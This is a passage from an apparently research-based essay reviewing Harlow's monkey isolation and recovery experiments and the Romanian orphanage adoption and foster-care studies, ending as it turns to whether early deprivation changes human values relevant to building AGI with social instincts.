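Isolation at a later age can still do serious harm if the conditions are harsh enough. Harlow designed a "vertical chamber", a steel trough with sloping sides, to produce abnormal behaviour faster than ordinary isolation did. Four monkeys aged 6 to 13 months spent 30 days in these chambers. They came out rocking, huddling and clasping themselves much more than before, and the two followed for almost a year recovered little. However, these monkeys had grown up in individual cages, so they were not socially normal to begin with.

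Three-year-old monkeys reacted differently. After up to 80 days in the chambers, they moved about less and clung to one another, as much younger monkeys do. Perhaps they had already learned to seek comfort from other monkeys, whereas the younger monkeys in the other experiments had only themselves to hold. The experiments differed in too many ways to settle this.

### What was missing from the chamber?

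An isolated monkey lacks a mother and playmates, but also movement, variety and most ordinary sights and sounds. It then encounters all of these at once when it is released. Any of these deprivations, or the sudden exposure, could have caused some of the harm.

Experimenters tested whether the shock of release caused the isolates' abnormal behaviour by letting some of them get used to the test surroundings while still in isolation. McKinney and colleagues report that this made no substantial difference to their later social behaviour. Isolated infants also begin to rock and grasp themselves within their first month, long before their release. So shock at the new surroundings cannot be the main explanation.

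Fear may still have mattered, because a monkey that is used to a room can still be terrified of the other monkeys in it. In *Environmental Influences* (1968), William Mason, who had worked with Harlow, argues that isolates are often too frightened to learn from being around others. A monkey that crouches in a corner or attacks everyone who approaches gets little practice at anything else. Mason mentions male chimpanzees that were isolated for their first 21 months and then moved gradually into more complex surroundings. As adults, they mated successfully with experienced females.

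McKinney and colleagues gave the antipsychotic chlorpromazine to four monkeys, aged two and a half, that had spent their first year in partial isolation and undergone other traumatic treatment. Within four to eight weeks the monkeys huddled and clasped themselves less, and some began to play a little. The researchers could not tell whether the drug had reduced the monkeys' fear or worked in some other way. If it did reduce fear, the result would fit Byrnes's circuit, which also predicts fear.

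Mason divides the effects of deprivation into four parts: abnormal movements such as rocking, excessive fear, failure to combine movements into complete patterns such as mating, and failure to respond to social signals. He thinks these have partly separate causes. Rocking, for example, might replace the motion an infant normally feels as its mother carries it.

To test this, Mason and Gershon Berkson separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers at birth and gave each one a cloth-covered dummy. Three infants had a dummy that moved around the cage on an irregular schedule, and three had an identical one that stayed still. All three monkeys with still dummies developed persistent rocking, while none of those with moving dummies did. The monkeys with moving dummies were also less fearful and quicker to approach people. A moving dummy could come up to an infant unexpectedly or pull away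 from it, and the infants chased it and wrestled with it. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that at least one symptom of isolation, rocking, comes from a lack of movement rather than a lack of other monkeys.

Sensory deprivation cannot explain all the effects of isolation, though. Monkeys in partial isolation could see and hear others all day, yet Knowt lists repetitive movements, hostility and an inability to form adequate social bonds among the effects. The three macaques raised by masked carers had company but saw no faces, and they joined other juveniles without obvious trouble.

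### Contact, mothers and playmates

In his best-known experiments, Harlow gave infants artificial mothers. In the version that *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes, each infant lived with two, one of wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. Only the wire mother provided food, yet the infants spent far more time with the cloth one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*, infants in an unfamiliar place explored it when their cloth mother was there and ran back to her when something startled them. Without her, they huddled in a ball and sucked their thumbs.

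These results are evidence against the idea that infants become attached to whoever feeds them. They are weaker evidence against the broader allostasis account, in which an infant learns to value whoever relieves its needs, because clinging to cloth also seems to calm a frightened monkey.

The timing of contact may also matter. Harlow (1959), in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, describes four infants that had no physical contact with a dummy or another monkey for about eight months. He then gave them cloth and wire mothers, but they drew much less reassurance from the cloth ones than other infants did. He concluded that they could no longer form a lasting bond, but later recovery experiments showed that this was too strong a conclusion to draw from trying only inanimate mothers as a remedy.

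*A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a comparison in which warmth seems to have had a similar effect. One infant monkey started with a warm artificial mother, changed to a cold one, and became much less affectionate and adventurous until the warm one came back. Another started with the cold mother and never became as affectionate as the first. Because each condition had only one monkey, the difference could have been due to temperament.

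Infant monkeys can do without a mother to a surprising extent if they have playmates. The young monkeys that later helped isolates to recover had been separated from their mothers at birth. They lived with cloth dummies and spent two hours a day with one another, and Harlow and Suomi considered their social development relatively normal. McKinney and colleagues go further and state that, in general, every laboratory rearing condition except isolation can produce socially normal rhesus monkeys, though they may develop more slowly or differently. Mason points out that a mother cuffs her infant, restrains it and takes its food as well as comforting it, so she could presumably make up for some of the practice it misses without playmates.

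Monkeys described as "socially normal" can still have other problems. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* compares 14 monkeys that grew up with peers but no mother with 11 whose mothers raised them, and reports abnormal anxious behaviour in the peer-raised group. The mother-raised infants had also lived in a larger group with several adults, so the mothers may not account for the whole difference.

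Losing a mother affects an infant differently from never having had one. In an early Wisconsin experiment, four mothers and their infants lived in separate units around a play area that only the infants could enter. When the infants were six or seven months old, the experimenters shut them out of the units for three weeks. The infants were still together and could see their mothers through a transparent panel, but their chasing games almost disappeared. Infants that had never had a mother played readily with their peers. So a mother's absence suppressed play only in infants that had already become attached to her.

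This reaction also differs between species. McKinney and colleagues summarise experiments by Charles Kaufman and Leonard Rosenblum, who removed mothers from groups of pigtail and bonnet macaques for four weeks. Five-month-old pigtails became agitated and then depressed, while bonnets of the same age only protested. Strongin and colleagues cite differences between rhesus and pigtail macaques after total isolation. They add that isolated chimpanzees, which are more closely related to us, behave much like isolated rhesus monkeys. If two macaque species can differ this much, we can infer little about how long a human child could go without company from the length of isolation that harms a rhesus monkey.

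### Motherless mothers

The experimenters also wanted to know how females raised in isolation would treat their own young. Few would mate, so the experimenters made some pregnant by force, using a device that held them in position. Harlow called them "motherless mothers". The name is a little misleading, because these females had also grown up without playmates, so their failings cannot be attributed to the lack of a mother alone.

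Most of these mothers ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them. Bill Seay, Bruce Alexander and Harlow described such mothers in 1964. In a follow-up, *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, Arling and Harlow (1967) observed the animals for longer, balanced the numbers of male and female infants, and again found their mothering clearly deficient.

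The infants that survived kept trying to cling to their mothers no matter how often the mothers pushed them away. To the experimenters' surprise, the mothers' violence gradually decreased. From the fourth month on, infants that had managed to get close were punished less than the infants of normal mothers, and their mothers let them nurse more.

Many of these females later had a second or third infant. Harlow and Suomi report that those who had come to accept their first infant were adequate or good mothers to the next. Most of those who had ignored or abused the first for six months treated later ones badly too. Harlow and Suomi infer that the first infants had acted as therapists. That is plausible, but the mothers who accepted their infants may have been less disturbed from the start, which would explain how they treated both infants. The paper does not report how many mothers were in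 each group. Mason notes that the only deprived females known to have cared adequately for a first infant were described as "tractable", which suggests that temperament mattered.

Even the mothers who improved did not become normal in other ways, and their sexual behaviour remained inappropriate. If their infants did change them, the change was specific to mothering.

### Recovery with younger companions

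By the late 1960s the laboratory had tried several remedies for isolation, with little success. The company of other monkeys helped only partly, but it achieved more than showing isolates slides of monkeys during isolation, introducing them gradually to the test room, or punishing them for keeping away from others. Harlow and Suomi thought company fell short because an isolate first had to learn to tolerate being touched, which it could not do while ordinary age-mates were attacking it. They believed it then needed a partner that could teach it something more.

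A cloth dummy met only the first requirement. Four monkeys that had been isolated for six months began to cling to heated dummies within days of receiving them, and became less disturbed. After two weeks the experimenters housed the monkeys in pairs, and they started to play almost at once. But their play was clumsy and had not markedly improved six months later.

Harlow and Suomi decided that a normal monkey three or four months old would meet both requirements. Such an infant still clings, does not attack, and is only beginning to play. They paired four male isolates aged six months with four females aged three months. For a month, each isolate spent two hours a day, three days a week, with the female in the neighbouring cage. Over the following 20 weeks, the experimenters gradually replaced these meetings with playroom sessions for two isolates and two females.

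At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the females went over and clung to them. In the cages, the isolates clung back within a week and played within two. In the playroom, clinging and play each took about a month. Meanwhile the females' play became more complex, so the isolates met new demands in roughly the order an infant normally would. By the age of one year, the isolates explored, moved around and played about as much as the females, and by the sixth month of treatment they rocked no more than the females. Their play had recovered completely in the familiar cages and almost completely in the playroom.

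| Company that the isolates had | Could they have contact without being attacked? | Did a partner have normal social skills? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monkeys of the same age | No | Yes | Limited play, only with other isolates |
| Cloth dummies, then other isolates | Yes | No | Less disturbance, crude play |
| Their own infants | Yes | Very few | Some became adequate mothers, but sexual behaviour stayed abnormal |
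| Ordinary monkeys three months younger | Yes | Yes, and still developing | Almost complete recovery |

Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, while females mostly chase each other. By the end, the isolates were playing like males. They could not have copied this from their female companions, so an inborn tendency had apparently survived six months of isolation and needed only a suitable occasion to appear. Harlow and Suomi still thought imitation accounted for much of the recovery.

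The experiment had weaknesses. It included only four isolates, all male, and their companions were all female, so the females' gentler play may have been part of the remedy. Harlow and Suomi relied on earlier studies for comparison with untreated isolates. The isolates were also only about a year old at the end, too young to show whether they would mate or raise offspring normally. But the laboratory repeated the result, and Strongin and colleagues cite a second successful experiment from 1974. In 1975, Melinda Novak and Harlow reported considerable recovery in monkeys that had spent their whole first year in isolation, also with the help of younger companions.

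These results count strongly against the view that early isolation destroys the capacity for social life. Isolates that failed with age-mates succeeded with a different kind of company, much like the songbirds that could still learn from a live tutor. Had the experimenters tested them only with age-mates, they would have concluded that a critical period had closed by the end of the first year at the latest. McKinney and colleagues reject this "rigid fatalistic, critical-period hypothesis". Still, recovery at six or twelve months does not show that monkeys can recover at any age.

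### Treating adult isolates

Strongin and colleagues tried the same remedy on a much older animal, an 11-year-old female that had spent her first nine months in total isolation and had lived alone in a cage ever since. They housed her with a three-month-old infant for 20 weeks and watched them for five minutes a day.

Social behaviour rose from 0.7 per cent of what the observers recorded of her in the first four weeks to 16.6 per cent in the last four. She slept beside the infant, groomed it a little and sometimes let it nurse. She behaved in much the same way with an unfamiliar infant, so she had not simply got used to one individual. Self-biting, self-slapping and similar behaviour made up 16 per cent of the total when she lived alone, 9 per cent in her first weeks with the infant and 6 per cent at the end. The decline over the 20 weeks was not statistically significant.

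Strongin and colleagues then moved her into a large run with six other adult isolates. She stopped all social behaviour for two weeks, her disturbed behaviour rose to 11 per cent, and months later she still avoided the others.

Her age was not the only difference between her and Harlow and Suomi's monkeys, so the result does not show that the treatment came too late. She had also lived alone for another ten years, long enough for her habits to become fixed. The final test was also much harder. Harlow and Suomi's isolates had moved from one gentle partner to small groups over several months, whereas she went straight from an infant to six disturbed and aggressive adults. Nobody tried anything in between, such as a few calm juveniles.

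Other adults have had mixed results. Strongin and colleagues mention a 15-year-old male from partial isolation that became more sociable during seven months with an infant but kept biting and slapping himself. In Missakian (1972), *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, three severely disturbed males joined a group as adults, and two of them afterwards paced and injured themselves less. These few cases suggest that adults can still gain social behaviour, but that getting rid of old habits may require separate treatment, which Strongin and colleagues recommend.

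### The ethical case against the experiments

The experiments deliberately caused severe suffering, and many people think they should never have taken place. The *Maternal Deprivation Report*, from the anti-vivisection society AAVS, counts more than 250 maternal-deprivation studies on primates. In Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* (2015), a researcher who had studied wild baboons argued that animal models translate poorly to human mental illness. She also objected that infants in Suomi's US government laboratory still spent 22 hours a day without a cage mate.

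*Monsters Harry Harlow and Stephen Suomi* also objects that the harm was already well known. René Spitz had described the effects of institutional care on children in the 1940s, and John Bowlby had reviewed such evidence for the World Health Organization before Harlow's isolation studies began. This is a strong objection to the basic isolation experiments, since they weren't needed to show that infants need care. It is weaker against the work on dummies and younger companions, because observers of neglected children could not separate the effects of touch, movement and playmates, and Bowlby acknowledged that sceptics doubted whether the damage was permanent.

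That later work still depended on first harming the animals. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* says that ethical rules would most likely forbid the most extreme procedures. Researchers are therefore unlikely to repeat the main experiments with larger groups, so some of the most informative results will still come from three or four monkeys.

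## What became of the children from Romania's orphanages?

Many children who spent more than six months in Romania's orphanages before joining British families still had social and attention problems in their twenties. But by then most had normal IQs, and about a fifth had never shown any of the problems studied. In a later trial in Bucharest, researchers randomly chose which children to move to foster families, and found that leaving an institution caused lasting improvement. Neither project settles whether the children had missed a sensitive period, because those who left later had also stayed longer.

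### Life in the institutions

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania from 1965 until the revolution of 1989, wanted a larger workforce. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) describes how his government banned abortion and contraception, made women undergo gynaecological examinations at work, and took a "celibacy tax" from the pay of those who had fewer than four or five children. Many parents were too poor to keep the children they had, and placing a child in state care carried no stigma. By the time of the revolution, more than 170,000 children lived in overcrowded institutions.

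Children in Romania's orphanages lived with extremely poor hygiene, too little food, little individual care, and little social or intellectual stimulation, according to *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017). Infections killed many of them, and some estimates put the death rate at 40 per cent each winter. Conditions later improved in some places, but the Bucharest institutions that researchers entered in 2001 still had 12 children to each caregiver, according to the review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*.

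Unlike Harlow's isolated monkeys, the children had company all day, but no particular adult gave them consistent, responsive care. We can therefore learn from their histories how lacking such care affects children who aren't isolated.

### The British adoptees

Television pictures of the institutions reached the West early in 1990, and thousands of foreign families then adopted Romanian children. The adoptions gave researchers a natural experiment, because severe deprivation ended abruptly when a child joined a stable and usually well-off family.

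For the English and Romanian Adoptees study, the child psychiatrist Michael Rutter and his colleagues recruited 165 children who had come to Britain from Romania between February 1990 and September 1992, aged two weeks to 43 months. Most had entered an institution in their first months of life, though 21 had come straight from their parents' homes. For comparison, the researchers recruited 52 children who had been adopted within Britain before the age of six months and had not experienced deprivation. They assessed the children at 6, 11 and 15 years and again at 22 to 25.

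Most of the Romanian children arrived with profound developmental delays, and many caught up quickly. By the age of six, those who had spent less than six months in an institution were hard to tell apart from the British adoptees. Many of those who had stayed longer still had marked problems. The researchers have since analysed the two groups separately, with 67 children in the short-stay group and 98 in the long-stay group. (Some later papers count 64 and 101.)

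The researchers chose six months as the cutoff because risk was as low as among the British adoptees for shorter stays, but rose sharply for stays of between 6 and 12 months. Each month beyond that added little. If every month had done equal harm, a child who stayed for 40 months would have been far worse off than one who stayed for ten.

A step like this could mean that infants need something in the second half of their first year that the institutions did not provide, or that a child of any age can withstand only about six months of neglect. Nearly all the children had entered close to birth, so the study cannot separate the effect of age from that of time spent in the institution. The researchers acknowledge that they could not examine sensitive periods in any detail.

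Not every analysis shows a step. Zeanah and colleagues cite earlier results from the same children at ages four and six, in which the number of signs of attachment disorder rose linearly with the length of deprivation. Six-year-olds who approached strangers indiscriminately had spent an average of 22 months in deprivation, compared with 11 months for those with no such signs. These averages alone fit either a step or a steady rise.

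### The adoptees in their twenties

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues traced about three quarters of the adoptees as young adults. Only one adoption had broken down, and the long-stay and short-stay groups had grown up in similarly supportive families. The long-stay group still had higher rates of autism-like symptoms, disinhibited social engagement, and inattention and overactivity. These differences were present at age six and lasted through every later assessment. Adjusting for sex and birth weight did not change the results.

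| Outcome (per cent of group) | British adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed as young adults | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| No qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16 | 19 | 33 | 40 |
| Substantial use of mental health services, ages 15 to 23 | 10 | 23 | 43 |

The long-stay group's intelligence, by contrast, largely recovered. At six and eleven, IQs below 80 were much more common in this group, but by adulthood the difference had disappeared. The recovery may not have been complete, though. In a separate analysis by the same researchers, adults from the long-stay group had an average IQ of 96 if they had no disinhibited behaviour and 91 if they did, while the other adoptees averaged 103. The adult test was also shorter than the ones they had taken as children. Even so, the long-stay group kept catching up well into their teens, long after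 any proposed sensitive period in infancy.

Emotional problems, such as depression and anxiety, appeared late. At age six, the groups had nearly the same rate of these problems, but by their early twenties the long-stay adoptees had three to four times the rate of the others. Early deprivation may have left them more vulnerable to stress, with no visible effect until life became harder. Alternatively, years of social and attention problems may have worn them down. A later analysis of the same adoptees provides some support for the second explanation. It linked early deprivation to developmental problems, those problems to bullying, and bullying to poor mental health in adulthood.

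Outcomes varied widely within the long-stay group. Fifteen children (21 per cent) had none of the measured problems at any age, while 18 had at least one at every assessment. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suggest that genetic differences may help explain why some children avoided these problems. Because children with apparently similar histories ended up very differently, the spread of outcomes matters as much as the averages when predicting an outcome from an upbringing.

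### Friendliness towards strangers

Disinhibited social engagement is perhaps the most distinctive result of institutional care. A child with this pattern may approach an unfamiliar adult, sit too close and ask very personal questions. The researchers measured it by asking parents whether the adoptee was too friendly with strangers, intrusive, or unaware of social boundaries.

Of the 72 long-stay adoptees assessed as adults, 21 still showed this pattern, which psychiatrists had regarded as a problem of childhood. The rate was about six times that in the short-stay group. Parents might have been describing the child they remembered, so interviewers who did not know the adoptees' earlier results also watched for the behaviour during a home visit. They saw some in 41 per cent of the adults whose parents had reported the pattern, and in about 1 per cent of the adoptees with little or no deprivation.

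A child can form an attachment late and still lack ordinary wariness of strangers. At six, 53 per cent of the disinhibited adoptees, who treated strangers as friends, were securely attached to their adoptive parents, compared with 79 per cent of the rest. In adulthood the two groups described their relationships with their parents in much the same way. These findings count against psychiatrists' early classification of the behaviour as a disorder of attachment, and suggest that attachment and wariness depend on experience in different ways.

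The adults with this pattern were no more anxious, depressed or dissatisfied with life than the other long-stay adoptees. They were more often unemployed, but inattention and lower IQ accounted for that statistically. A few had found work in sales, where their openness helped. The researchers conclude that the behaviour may be fairly harmless in adults, though with only 21 people they could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage. Parents and clinicians worry that trusting people too readily invites exploitation.

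Unlike Harlow's isolated monkeys, which were terrified of others, many of these children were not wary enough. The difference in upbringing may explain this. A monkey in a steel chamber has no experience of others, whereas a child in an orphanage sees adults every day, and any of them may provide what food or comfort she gets. In Byrnes's circuit, she would have many chances to learn that adults in general are worth approaching, but hardly any to learn that one of them is special. Overfriendliness may even have been useful in an institution, because a child who charmed whoever was on duty could get more attention. If so, it is partly a learned strategy that persisted after the children left, and calling it damage would be misleading.

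### Quasi-autism

Rutter and his colleagues did not expect to find autism among the adoptees, because it usually has strong genetic roots and researchers had long since rejected the theory that cold parenting causes it. Yet they identified 20 children with marked autistic features at the age of four or six, through clinical interviews and observation, and eight more at about eleven, through a questionnaire. All 28 had spent more than six months in institutions. The researchers excluded two who had other biological risks, such as fetal alcohol syndrome, which left 26 of the 101 children who had stayed that long. Only one of the 52 British adoptees had an autism diagnosis.

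Rutter called the pattern "quasi-autism" because it looked unusual for autism. The children approached people more than autistic children typically do. Many had intense preoccupations with things like watches, light switches or new £10 notes, and some were fascinated by smells or textures. More of the children were girls than one would expect, and some children improved between the ages of four and six. In 2003, Zeanah and colleagues still described dramatic improvement after adoption as one of the pattern's distinguishing features.

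That proved too optimistic. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, in *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023), followed the 26 into their twenties and found that symptoms had persisted after some 20 years in well-functioning families. Repetitive behaviour had eased a little, but communication difficulties had worsened. Among those with quasi-autism, 59 per cent were unemployed, compared with 26 per cent of the other long-stay adoptees, and half had never lived independently, compared with 23 per cent. Only 57 per cent had ever had a romantic relationship, compared with 86 per cent. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem, satisfaction with life or the quality of their relationships with their parents.

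The children who developed quasi-autism and those who did not had spent almost the same time in institutions, about 19 months on average, so a longer stay cannot explain the difference. This fits the idea of a threshold after which further months make little difference. It also means that much of the outcome depends on factors other than the length of deprivation, presumably including differences between the children.

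Even without an experiment, there is a strong case that deprivation was a cause of these children's autistic features. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues consider whether parents gave up children who seemed odd, but most children entered the orphanages in their first months, when signs of autism are extremely hard to spot. Poverty and poor health in pregnancy could have raised the risk somewhat, but known effects of this kind are far too small to produce autistic features in a quarter of a group.

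In *What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?*, Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues (2025) compared the 26 adoptees with 45 autistic young people from London, 21 of them aged 11 and 24 aged 15. Parents answered a 32-item questionnaire. At 11, the London group had about 17 symptoms on average and the adoptees about nine. At 15, the totals no longer differed significantly. The two groups had similar levels of emotional and behavioural problems at both ages.

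The adoptees still differed from the London group in some ways. Their communication problems were mostly in how they spoke, including odd phrases, made-up words and confused pronouns. At 15, they were nearly twice as likely as the London group to ask socially inappropriate questions, which may reflect the overlap with disinhibited behaviour. Their difficulties with social give and take were milder and tended to fade by adulthood. Sixteen of the 26 adoptees were female, compared with nine of the 45 in the London group. The London 11-year-olds and 15-year-olds were different people, so the apparent drop in their symptoms may come from who happened to be in each small group.

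Anyone who judged only by behaviour in adolescence could therefore confuse two conditions with different origins.

### The Bucharest trial

The British researchers had no control over who left an institution or when. In 2001 an American team and Romanian officials began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which remains the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. According to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, the team considered all children under 31 months in the city's institutions and excluded those who had serious medical conditions or were about to be adopted. This left 136 children, whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth.

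The researchers wrote the children's identifiers on slips of paper and drew them from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half the children went to foster care and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team recruited and paid for its own network of 56 families. Social workers visited regularly and encouraged the foster parents to commit to the child as they would to their own. The foster children were between about 7 and 33 months old when they moved in with their foster families, and just under 23 months on average. The team also followed a group of Romanian children who had always lived with their own families.

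Leaving children in institutions that the researchers believed to be harmful raises an ethical problem. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, argue that randomised trials with such children are neither ethical nor feasible, because they withhold help that might work. The Bucharest team responds that nearly all the children would have stayed in institutions without the trial, and that nobody kept a child in one for the sake of the study. Children in either group could return to their parents, be adopted or move to government foster care as it became available. The Romanian authorities took over support for the foster families when the children reached 54 months of age and the trial ended. This addresses the objection that the trial made some children worse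 off. It addresses less fully the objection that existing evidence already justified placing as many children as the money allowed, starting with those in greatest need.

### What foster care changed

When the children were 42 months old, the researchers observed how they reacted when a caregiver left them briefly in an unfamiliar room and then came back. More of the foster children showed secure attachment, using the caregiver as a source of comfort. Age at placement seemed to matter. Anna Smyke and colleagues reported in 2010 that children placed before about 24 months were more likely to be securely attached than those placed later.

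The 24-month boundary is less precise than it sounds, because it falls close to the average age at placement and so divides a group of fewer than 70 children roughly in half. If the chance of secure attachment had declined gradually from 7 to 33 months, the younger half would still have done better than the older half, so the difference between them cannot show that anything in particular happened at 24 months.

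In 2023 the Bucharest researchers pooled 7,088 observations of 130 of the children, made between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. They compared the children by the group they had been randomly assigned to, regardless of where each child lived afterwards. This keeps the comparison randomised, but it probably understates the benefits of family life, because by the age of 18 all but 13 of the children assigned to care as usual had also moved to families.

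The researchers expressed every measure on a common scale, roughly

effect size = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely individuals' scores vary. The largest effects were on IQ and on disorders of social relatedness, with sizes between 0.35 and 0.60. On an IQ test with the usual standard deviation of 15, that would be a gain of 5 to 9 points. The two disorders of social relatedness were disinhibited social engagement and reactive attachment disorder, in which a child is withdrawn and seldom seeks comfort. Foster care also improved physical growth and reduced anxiety and depression, though the effect on mood was smaller. Behaviour problems such as aggression improved only in adolescence. Attention problems are missing from the list of outcomes that improved, which is consistent with their persistence among the British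 adoptees.

Most of these benefits had appeared by 30 months and lasted into late adolescence. Children placed earlier had higher IQs in early childhood, but the effect of age at placement had faded by adolescence, when stability became more important. By 16 to 18, 37 of 65 foster children had left their original foster family, and on average they did worse than those who had stayed. Disruption may have harmed them, or difficult children may have been more likely to lose their place, although the two groups had looked similar at the start.

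*Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025) examined attachment again when the children were 16. In the study, 121 adolescents told stories based on sets of prompt words, for example about a maths test that had gone badly. Raters who did not know the adolescents' histories scored each story from 1 to 7, according to how far a parent or friend noticed the trouble and helped. Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15, compared with 3.69 for those who had. The foster group averaged 3.79 and the care-as-usual group 3.60, a difference that was not statistically significant.

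The early advantage in attachment may therefore have disappeared by 16, or a modest benefit may remain that the sample was too small to detect. Stories are also an indirect measure, since a child may know what a helpful parent does without expecting such help himself. The quality of care at 8 and 12 years predicted the stories, but the quality at 30 and 42 months did not. Hare and colleagues infer that expectations of other people can still change through middle childhood. However, they measured early care by filming it and later care by the overall impressions of staff who knew the families, so the change in method could explain part of the difference between early and later care.

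Family care can also have unexpected drawbacks. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that when the participants were nearly 23 on average, those assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and a larger waist than those assigned to stay in institutions. Rapid catch-up growth after early deprivation may be responsible.

### What each design can prove

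Children in Bucharest were assigned to foster care at random, so the difference between the groups must come from the placement or from what followed it. Earlier researchers could not rule out that healthier or more appealing children had left institutions first. In the 1970s, Barbara Tizard found that children who left London nurseries for adoptive families between the ages of two and four did better than those who stayed or returned to their parents, but nobody could say how much of the difference was due to which children had been chosen.

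The Bucharest trial did not randomize the age at which children moved to foster care. All the children entered the trial at about the same time, so their age at placement depended largely on their date of birth, which is fairly arbitrary. But the older children had spent longer in the institution. They were also the ones no family had taken in the meantime, so they may have been a less promising group. The trial can show that foster care helped children placed at these ages. It provides much weaker evidence about whether moving earlier helped more, and none about children who enter an institution at two after a good start.

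The British study did not randomise children, but the timing of their departure partly made up for this. Children could leave only once the regime had fallen, so how long they stayed depended more on when they were born than on what they were like. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found no significant difference between the two Romanian groups in birth weight or in a small set of genes linked to developmental risk. If anything, high death rates would have left the hardiest children in the long-stay group, making deprivation look less harmful than it was.

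It is harder to say which kind of deprivation did the damage. The long-stay children had suffered hunger and repeated illness as well as neglect, and the British data cannot separate the effects of each. Other evidence suggests that social neglect did harm of its own. Children from institutions with adequate food and hygiene often have a similar cluster of problems, and Harlow's isolated monkeys were harmed even though they had enough to eat. In Bucharest, the foster families provided attention, stability, conversation and better living conditions together, so we cannot tell from the trial which of these a child needs. Researchers who improved care inside orphanages have come closer to answering that.

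### Six months or twenty-four?

The main projects seem to disagree about when the risk rises.

| Project | Whom the researchers compared | Boundary | What differed across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adoptees | Children with stays under and over 6 months | A step between 6 and 12 months | Autism-like symptoms, overfriendliness, inattention |
| Canadian adoptees | Children adopted before 4 months and children with stays of at least 8 months | Somewhere from 4 to 8 months | Behaviour problems, attachment disturbances, IQ |
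| Bucharest trial | Foster children placed at 7 to 33 months | About 24 months | Secure attachment at 42 months |

The Canadian boundary, which Zeanah and colleagues describe, results from the researchers' choice of groups, because they compared no children in between. It is consistent with the abrupt rise in risk in the British results but adds little evidence for it. The Bucharest trial could not have found a boundary at six months, because even its youngest foster child was older than that at placement. By the British results, almost every child in the trial had already passed the age at which risk rises.

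The boundaries also concern different abilities. Forming a bond with a new caregiver may remain fairly easy until about two, while wariness of strangers or some basis for communication may depend on earlier experience. Different circuits could easily develop on different timetables. The British finding that overfriendly children can be securely attached supports this explanation, since it shows that a child can form a secure attachment without developing normal wariness of strangers.

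Finally, the age at which risk rises can differ from the age at which a remedy becomes less effective. The British step shows how much deprivation it takes before problems persist despite ordinary family life. The Bucharest boundary, if real, concerns how well a particular remedy works in children who are already deprived.

### Can good care undo overfriendliness?

Researchers in the two projects have reached different conclusions about whether good care reduces disinhibited behaviour. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues describe the lasting effects of deprivation, including disinhibited behaviour, as apparently unaffected by years of nurture. In Bucharest, disorders of social relatedness were among the problems that responded best to foster care.

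Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 children become overfriendly if they stay in an institution, 35 if they move to a foster family at two, and 5 if they never enter an institution. The Bucharest researchers would compare 60 with 35 and correctly conclude that foster care works. The British researchers, who had no group that stayed behind, would compare 35 with 5 and conclude, also correctly, that the problem persists.

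Other differences may contribute. The Bucharest foster parents had regular professional support, which adoptive parents usually lack. Caregivers also provided the symptom scores, and a foster mother may describe a child more kindly than a staff member would. That could exaggerate the benefit of foster care, at least in the early years, when most of the comparison children still lived in institutions.

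The 2026 analysis of the British adoptees suggests that the behaviour can also change after early childhood. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues looked at two kinds of professional help before age 11, psychological therapy and special support at school, and tracked symptoms from 11 to the early twenties. Therapy was associated with greater improvement in disinhibited behaviour and attention, and school support with greater improvement in autism-like symptoms and IQ. These associations held after the researchers controlled for the length of deprivation, but neither kind of help predicted better mental health in adulthood.

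If therapy caused the improvement, the adoptees would resemble Harlow and Suomi's isolated monkeys, which recovered with a special kind of company after ordinary company had failed. But the researchers did not assign the therapy and do not know what it consisted of. Children with more severe symptoms were more likely to receive help, and they also had more room to improve. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, children who had suffered more bullying, family stress and other misfortunes also improved more in their autism-like and attention symptoms, though the misfortunes presumably did not cause the improvement.

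## Does early deprivation change what people value, or only how they relate to others?

The best-known findings from Romania's orphanages concern attachment, attention and behaviour with strangers. Compassion, honesty and respect for norms would matter more to anyone hoping to build an AGI with human social instincts, but researchers have measured them much less often. The limited evidence suggests that deprivation leaves some people less concerned about others, at least according to their parents. Few of them behave antisocially, though, and part of what looks like indifference may be trouble understanding people.

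Values are the things a person seeks or avoids for their own sake. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to them. A man who walks past a crying colleague may not care that she is unhappy, but he may also have failed to notice, or be afraid of saying the wrong thing. Better information could correct an AGI that cares about people but misreads them. It would not make an AGI care if it already reads people well, and that AGI would use the information for other goals.

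### Callousness and conduct

Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for a lack of guilt and empathy and little concern for others. They usually measure these traits with a questionnaire in which a parent or the young person scores each of 24 statements from 0 to 3.

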